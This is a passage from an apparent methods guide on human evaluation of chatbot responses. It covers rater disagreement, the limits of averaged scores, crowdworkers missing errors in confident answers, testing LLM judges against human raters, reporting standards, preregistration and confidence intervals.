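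The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places among those in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unrestricted ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

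In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is probably true, but noise could produce the same figure. If everyone had identical taste, and the best model's responses were on average two thirds of a standard deviation better than those of the other three, which were all equally good, people would still pick the best model only about 45% of the time. The standard deviation here includes both noise and the variation in quality among each model's responses.

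It is hard to separate error from real disagreement in PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts and the models answered them live. Kirk and colleagues found groups of people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Their preferences still differed, but they did not all see the same responses.

Datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses avoid this problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two of them. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers used all the ratings, including those that NVIDIA had discarded for disagreeing. In 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, raters preferred different responses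 and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 such pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed, and drew up a list of ten causes. They then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
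|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words and the other 53, and a rater could reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that style or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes.

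That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. Many pairs on which everyone agrees also differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that raters' tastes differ either. If four people with identical taste each picked the better response 90% of the time, at least one of them would dissent on 34% of pairs.

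A better test would be to ask the same people again. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation, which it could not. Suppose ten people split five to five. If none of them has a real preference, about half of each group should switch sides when asked again. If they have firm but different preferences, nearly all of them should give the same answer as before.

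Even a stable disagreement may reflect the wording of the question more than the raters' values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could be consistent, so repeating the items would not expose the problem, but asking raters to explain a few of their choices might. The remedy would be to rewrite the question rather than build a different chatbot for each rater.

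Studies of chatbot responses have found a good deal of noise and some real differences in taste, so on present evidence neither view is right about all disagreement. These studies rarely collect the repeated judgements needed to estimate how much of each there is.

### When an average describes nobody

Suppose ten people score each of two responses from 1 to 5. The first response gets ten 3s, and the second gets five 1s and five 5s.

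| | Ten 3s | Five 1s and five 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 2.1 |
| Raters within one point of the mean | 10 | 0 |
| Share of 1s × share of 5s | 0 | 0.25 |

On the usefulness scale from the repaired question earlier, a 3 means that the user would have to fix something important or ask again. No rater judged the second response that way, since half could use it as it stood and half would have to start again. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help. With 1,000 raters split in the same way, the standard error of the mean would be only 0.06, but the mean still wouldn't match any rater's judgment.

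The average can also hide a choice that a developer would want to make deliberately. If everyone rated another system's response 3.2, it would have a higher average than the divisive response, even though half the users would be much happier with the divisive one.

The simplest remedy is to show how many raters gave each score. HelpSteer2 at first contained only average scores, so its users could not have told these two responses apart. NVIDIA has since added the individual ratings, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes. The last row of the table is adapted from a measure that Zhang and colleagues use to find divisive responses automatically. They trained a model to predict the distribution of scores, then multiplied the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. This method scored 0.65 at finding pairs on which people disagreed, where 0.5 is chance. Models trained to predict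 a single score did no better than chance.

Keeping every rating may also produce better training data. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, averaging them by 0.229 and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Requiring full consensus reduced it by only 0.039, perhaps partly because that leaves fewer training examples. The study presents this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the result is stronger evidence against discarding ratings than against averaging them.

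### Agreeing on the wrong answer

None of these measures can detect a mistake that the raters share. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a factual error, and two raters each flag only four of these 20, with two flagged by both. The raters agree on 96 of the 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.48, but each has missed 16 errors.

Something similar happened in Hosking and colleagues' second experiment, which varied how assertive the responses were. They collected 1,500 responses from five models, which were asked to summarise news, describe products or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers checked for errors, a second scored overall quality and a third scored assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves, about 60 in each style.

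The crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was widest for assertive responses. Crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the assertive responses than in the ordinary ones, while the researchers found slightly more. This difference can't be explained by the cautious responses tending to be shorter and so making fewer claims to check. The researchers' rates are rough, since they rest on about 60 responses per style, but the gap between them and the crowdworkers' rates is too large to be due to sampling chance.

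Confidence mattered more than complicated language. The crowdworkers reported errors at similar rates in simple and complex responses. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although this may be partly because good responses sound more confident. Training a model on such scores could make it sound more confident without making it right more often.

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested a wider range of deliberately created faults. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each type came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended faults.

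The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The 377 crowdworkers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, compared every pair of answer types in both orders for every question, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of these comparisons. The table shows some of the resulting Elo scores.

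| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowdworkers preferred long answers full of major errors to short correct ones. The Elo ratings of the two types differed by 55 points, which means the long answer would win 58% of the time. There was probably plenty of random clicking, but that could not have put the wrong answers ahead. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because each type of answer appeared in 880 comparisons.

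The experts ranked the correct answers first, but their scores are much less certain because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Their 137-point preference for the short correct answer over the long wrong one is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Their 270-point preference for the long correct answer over the equally long wrong one is more convincing.

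Asking about accuracy separately did not fix the problem. Crowdworkers scored short correct answers at 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955, while experts scored them at 1,040 and 787. Separate questions are still worth asking, but they don't give raters the knowledge to judge accuracy or make them check the answers.

Both studies used text from 2023 models. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, which may make rating harder. In the newer translation data that Almaghout and colleagues studied, raters' markings overlapped less for minor errors (0.23) than for major ones (0.32), on a measure where 1 is perfect. As systems improve, the differences between them are increasingly in minor errors. If chatbot responses follow the same pattern, raters will agree least on the errors that separate the best systems.

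### Using people to test an LLM judge

These problems matter even more when researchers use human ratings to decide whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. A high correlation with human ratings isn't enough to justify replacing them, because there is no agreed threshold for how high it must be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether the judge agrees with a group of human raters about as well as one member of the group agrees with the rest.

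The researchers recommend at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. The test then has five steps:

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the person set aside. For numerical scores, compare distances instead.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matched the group at least as well as the person did, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
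4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because a judge is cheaper, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what is left.
5. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that, on 100 items, the person matches the group better on 20, the judge does so on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the person's share is 85% and the judge's is 80%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the person's share to 65%. The judge's share is then 15 points higher, or about 2.5 standard errors, so the judge wins. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge leads by only 5 points, which is less than one standard error, so it does not win. A judge can therefore "beat" someone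 who was closer to the group more often. Passing the test means only that the judge is not much worse than a person, which may be enough for a researcher's purposes.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the only one where the task was to choose between two chatbots' conversations. Newer models might well do better.

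Low agreement among the people makes the test unreliable. If the remaining raters contradict one another, luck largely determines whether the judge or the person set aside comes closer to them, so a good judge may fail. But careless raters are easy to match, so a bad judge may pass. Suppose three people answer yes/no questions and are right only 60% of the time. The table shows how often two very different judges would beat one of these people on 100 items, before the correction for multiple tests.

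| Judge | No allowance | Allowance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 55% | 99% |
| Tosses a coin | 2% | 46% |

The perfect judge fails nearly half the time without an allowance, but with one, a judge that flips a coin passes nearly half the time. If the people were right 95% of the time, an allowance of 0.1 would separate the two judges almost perfectly. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the people agreed, and using more items and a smaller allowance when agreement is low. More items do help, but the first step should be to find out why the people disagreed.

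Almaghout and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. For translations between two languages other than English, three of their four models agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other. This was mainly because the people agreed so little, and the researchers warn against concluding that the models could replace human raters. The models were still useful for finding bad data. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, two rounds of human ratings barely agreed with each other, but Google's Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggested a problem with one of the rounds.

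Even when raters agree closely, their ratings are an unreliable standard if they share a bias. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test is one that always predicts the majority's label. A judge that caught errors the crowd had missed in confident responses would therefore score worse than one that missed them too. When factual accuracy matters, researchers should test a judge on items whose errors they have verified or planted themselves.

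A judge that copies the majority is also a poor guide where tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on, though it should have called more ties where people disagreed. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to predict how people's opinions will divide instead of naming one winner. If half the raters score a response 1 and half score it 5, such a judge should predict that split. Researchers can check the prediction only if they collect enough ratings to see the split.

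## Reporting the study so that others can judge it

Suppose a published table gives average scores of 71 for system A and 68 for system B. The table doesn't show what question the raters answered, how many raters the researchers excluded, or whether A would still lead without those exclusions. Readers can check these things only if the researchers report them.

### What papers report now

Mei and colleagues measured how much researchers report about their human evaluations. They started from 9,172 papers published at major computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. A keyword search and a majority vote among three language models picked out 1,891 papers in which people seemed to have evaluated longer machine-written texts. They sampled 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, found that 284 did contain such an evaluation, and recorded what each one reported about its first human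 evaluation.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of responses rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Picture or code of the rating interface | 28% |
| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | Just under 10% |
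| Data filtering | 6% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 items on the researchers' main list, although Mei and colleagues thought most studies should report 15 or 16.

These figures describe what papers reported, which can differ from what the researchers did. A paper counted as reporting an item if it mentioned it at all, however vaguely, so a single sentence of instructions could count as guidelines. A paper that doesn't mention filtering may have kept every rating or discarded half of them. Mei and colleagues' data therefore don't establish their claim that quality control is "rarely employed".

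*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The results suggest that reporting gradually improved, but papers still often left out raters' training, pay and agreement, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model. Mei and colleagues saw little change between 2023 and 2025, so much of the improvement may have come earlier. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that two people reading the same paper often disagreed about what it reported, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.585.

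### What happens when others repeat a study

Missing details make it very hard to repeat an experiment. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) searched papers from 2018 to 2022 for human evaluations to repeat. It excluded 61 of the 177 candidate papers for reasons such as high cost or the need for doctors as raters. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

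The researchers then wrote to all 116 papers' authors, and 39% replied. Many of them couldn't help, most often because they had since left a student position and nobody had kept the files. After several rounds of questions, the researchers had full details for experiments from 15 papers (13%). Some raters whom the papers had called experts turned out to be graduate students or colleagues.

Researchers chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Some published figures were wrong and made systems look better or worse than they were. One team had meant to shuffle the items but hadn't, and another had used a preferred rater's judgement instead of an average. In one study, only some raters had faced attention checks. Those who failed had to stop, but the ratings they had already given stayed in the results, and the original team couldn't say exactly what the checks had been. Six experiments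 are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but only someone with the original files could have found most of these.

Later attempts to repeat experiments had mixed results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six earlier experiments. In one experiment, raters chose which of two rewritten texts was closer in meaning to the original. Two laboratories each repeated it with 120 raters, and both ranked all four systems in the same order as the first experiment. In another, raters scored from 0 to 100 how well a rewritten sentence kept the original's meaning. The system that had come first of six, with 90 points, came last in the repeat, with 46.

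The least reassuring case concerned factual errors in scientific definitions. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of the second's and 67% of the third's. When two new raters repeated the work, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. Language models given the same task ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters, which is some evidence for the original result, but both studies would have been better with more than two raters.

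A repeat of a rating study can give quite different scores and still support the original conclusion. In a repeat of an experiment on the readability of questions about children's stories, the new raters scored all three systems 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale. The systems ranked in the same order, so the new raters were probably just stricter.

This complicates the finding that, across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, scores from relative judgements varied less between the original and the repeats than absolute ratings did. The averages were 16 and 23, on a measure where 0 means identical scores. Relative judgements have an advantage on this measure because they aren't affected by how severe the raters are. The difference is also only about one standard error, with 11 experiments of one kind and 10 of the other. The evidence for using more raters is a little stronger. Variation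 was below 23 in 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters, though these experiments differed from the others in many ways besides the number of raters.

### What to decide before collecting ratings

Researchers can preregister a study by depositing a dated plan that others can read before they collect data. The plan should state the main comparison, the exclusion rules and the normalisation method, because these choices can change which system scores highest.

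Suppose a team compares two systems using three ways of normalising the scores and four exclusion rules, which gives 12 possible results. If the systems were equally good and the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The real chance is lower because the tests use mostly the same ratings, but it is still above 5%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that sees a disappointing result may look harder for careless raters than one that sees the result it expected.

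A useful plan is specific enough for a stranger to apply. An invented example might read:

> The main result is system A's average usefulness score minus system B's, with usefulness rated from 0 to 100. We will stop when 60 people have finished. We will exclude all ratings from anyone who gets fewer than eight of the ten known-answer items right. We will not exclude individual ratings. We will use the original scores, and report z-scores as a check.

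A plan that says only "we will remove low-quality responses" leaves every important decision open. Running the analysis on made-up ratings first helps find gaps in the plan, such as having no rule for someone who stops after 39 of 40 items. Researchers can still depart from the plan if something unexpected happens, provided they say so and also report the result of the planned analysis.

Belz and Thomson (2025) provide a standard form, *HEDS 3.0*, for recording the details of a human evaluation. They recommend completing it before the experiment, as part of preregistration, and changing it afterwards only where necessary, for example if fewer people took part than expected. Researchers use the form to record the exact question raters saw, how they found the raters, how they combined the scores, and whether each rater was consistent and agreed with the others. They also distinguish between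 excluding a rater and excluding only some of that rater's ratings.

Researchers filling in the form are told to leave excluded people out of the total number of raters, and no separate question covers how many people or ratings each exclusion rule removed. Researchers should add those numbers. Answers can also be too general to be useful. Belz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a third party could fill in the form, since the places where that person gets stuck show what the paper has left out.

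Researchers can report later checks together with a preregistered plan, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They recruited 165 online workers to classify political texts, disabled copying and pasting, and used several checks for bots and poor data. Their appendix contains the preregistered hypotheses, the results and the robustness checks. In a rating study, any stricter filters that researchers think of after seeing the data belong among the robustness checks, where readers can compare the filtered results with the planned ones.

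### What to publish afterwards

A report should quote the instructions word for word, because small changes in them can have large effects. Nakamura and colleagues classified one set of texts themselves, then rewrote the instructions to define terms more clearly and explain how to handle mixed cases. When they classified the same texts again, their agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Practice may have helped, but the change is large. For most of the 14 earlier studies they repeated, they had to reconstruct the instructions from the published articles.

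A screenshot of the interface can show details missing from the instructions, such as whether the slider started in the middle or whether raters had to scroll to see the second response. The description of the raters should say where they came from, what the entry requirements were and what relevant knowledge they had, since "three experts" could mean three pharmacists or three of the researchers' students. The fee is hard to interpret without the median time, because $5 for ten minutes and $5 for an hour will attract different people, who will take different amounts of care.

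The raw ratings are the most useful thing to publish, with one row for each rating. Each row needs an anonymous code for the rater, codes for the prompt and the system, the score, the time taken and the item's position in the session. Excluded ratings should stay in the file, marked with the reason. With the rater codes, other people can normalise the scores, recalculate agreement and test a different exclusion rule, which they can't do if the file contains only averages.

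Researchers should create the rater codes at random, because account numbers copied from the recruitment platform might identify people. An exact age combined with a small town or rare occupation can also identify someone, so broad groups are safer. Researchers should also check written comments for identifying details.

It is best to have a script calculate every number in the paper from the same file. Mei and colleagues include a sample paragraph in their paper to show how little space good reporting takes. It gives the agreement on multiple-choice questions in their own study as a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3, but their methods section gives 0.46 and 0.52. The mistake hardly affects their conclusions, but it shows how easily even careful researchers can leave an old figure in a draft.

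### Confidence intervals when people rate more than once

If 60 people each give 40 ratings, most software for comparing two averages will treat the 2,400 ratings as independent unless the researcher specifies otherwise. The calculation then leaves out the design effect described earlier, and the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

There is a simple remedy when every rater scores both systems equally often. The researcher calculates A's lead separately for each rater and then treats those leads as the data:

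standard error = standard deviation of the raters' leads / √(number of raters)

Suppose 60 raters each score responses from systems A and B to a different set of 20 prompts. A leads by 3 points on average, and its lead has a standard deviation of 9 points across raters. The standard error is 9/√60 = 1.16, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3. If the individual scores have a standard deviation of 22 points, treating them all as independent would give a narrower interval, from 1.2 to 4.8.

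When some people rate more responses than others, researchers can use a bootstrap that keeps each person's ratings together. The computer draws 60 raters at random from the original 60, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates A's lead using all the ratings from each rater drawn, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several people rated the same prompts, the calculation should allow for that too, for example with a mixed-effects model.

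Having only a few raters makes the interval very wide. Suppose three people had done all the work in this example, with 800 ratings each. Their individual leads would be less noisy, so the standard deviation might be 6.5 points instead of 9, but the interval would still be about 16 points either side of the average. Such a study can show what those three people preferred, but it provides very little evidence about what anyone else would prefer.

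### A sensitivity table

A sensitivity table shows how much the result depends on the researchers' choices. **The table below is for an invented study**, which continues the 60-rater example and follows the plan quoted above. Each row after the first shows the result after one change to the raw data.

| Analysis | Raters | Ratings of A | Ratings of B | A's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
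| Raw scores | 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3.0 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Normalised (z-scores turned back into points) | 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2.8 | 0.6 to 5.0 |
| Without 10 raters who failed the checks (planned main result) | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.0 to 6.2 |
| Without 60 outlying ratings | 60 | 1,188 | 1,152 | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.4 |

A is ahead in every row, but the interval in the last row includes zero. All four rows use mostly the same ratings, so counting them as a three-to-one win for A would be a mistake. It is better to ask what changed in the last row.

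The outlier rule removed 48 ratings of system B and 12 of system A. If the removed scores averaged 10 points, then 4% of B's responses and 1% of A's had received very low scores, and these responses account for more than half of A's lead.

The researchers should now read the 60 responses. If B recommended dangerous doses or wrote gibberish, the low scores were correct and A's lead is real. The most informative conclusion would then be that the systems are close on most prompts but B fails badly more often. If the responses failed to load on the raters' screens, those ratings should be excluded, and the study hasn't shown that A is better. Either way, the paper should keep the planned result as the main one and explain what the last row showed.

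Removing raters who click at random should widen the gap between the systems. Here, excluding ten raters with no preference raises the lead from 3.0 points to 3.6, the average among the other 50. If removing raters instead puts the other system ahead, the excluded raters must have preferred the original leader, and the researchers should check whether their rule has removed a group with different tastes.

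If one model leads another only after normalisation, the lead may come from raters who use a narrow part of the scale. Their results on known-answer items may help readers tell whether the lead reflects a real preference or amplified noise.

Sometimes a row differs only because it contains less data. If a strict rule removed half of the 60 raters and A's lead stayed at 3 points, the interval would widen to about −0.3 to 6.3. The lead would no longer be statistically significant, but because its size hadn't changed, there would be no reason to think that the excluded raters had created it.

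### Questions to ask about a published study

A paper that doesn't answer one of these questions may still describe a careful study, but readers will have to take more of it on trust.

1. What exact question did the raters answer, and did they have the knowledge and time to answer it?
2. How many people took part, where did they come from and how much did they earn per hour?
3. Did each rater see every system equally often, with the names hidden and the order shuffled?
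4. How many raters and ratings did each exclusion rule remove, and did one system lose more than another?
5. Did the researchers choose the main comparison, the exclusion rules and the normalisation before seeing the results?
6. Did they measure agreement before removing the ratings that disagreed?
7. Does the confidence interval allow for several ratings by the same person?
8. Does the winner also lead in the raw scores, and if not, which step changed the result?
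9. Could someone else recalculate the result from the published ratings?
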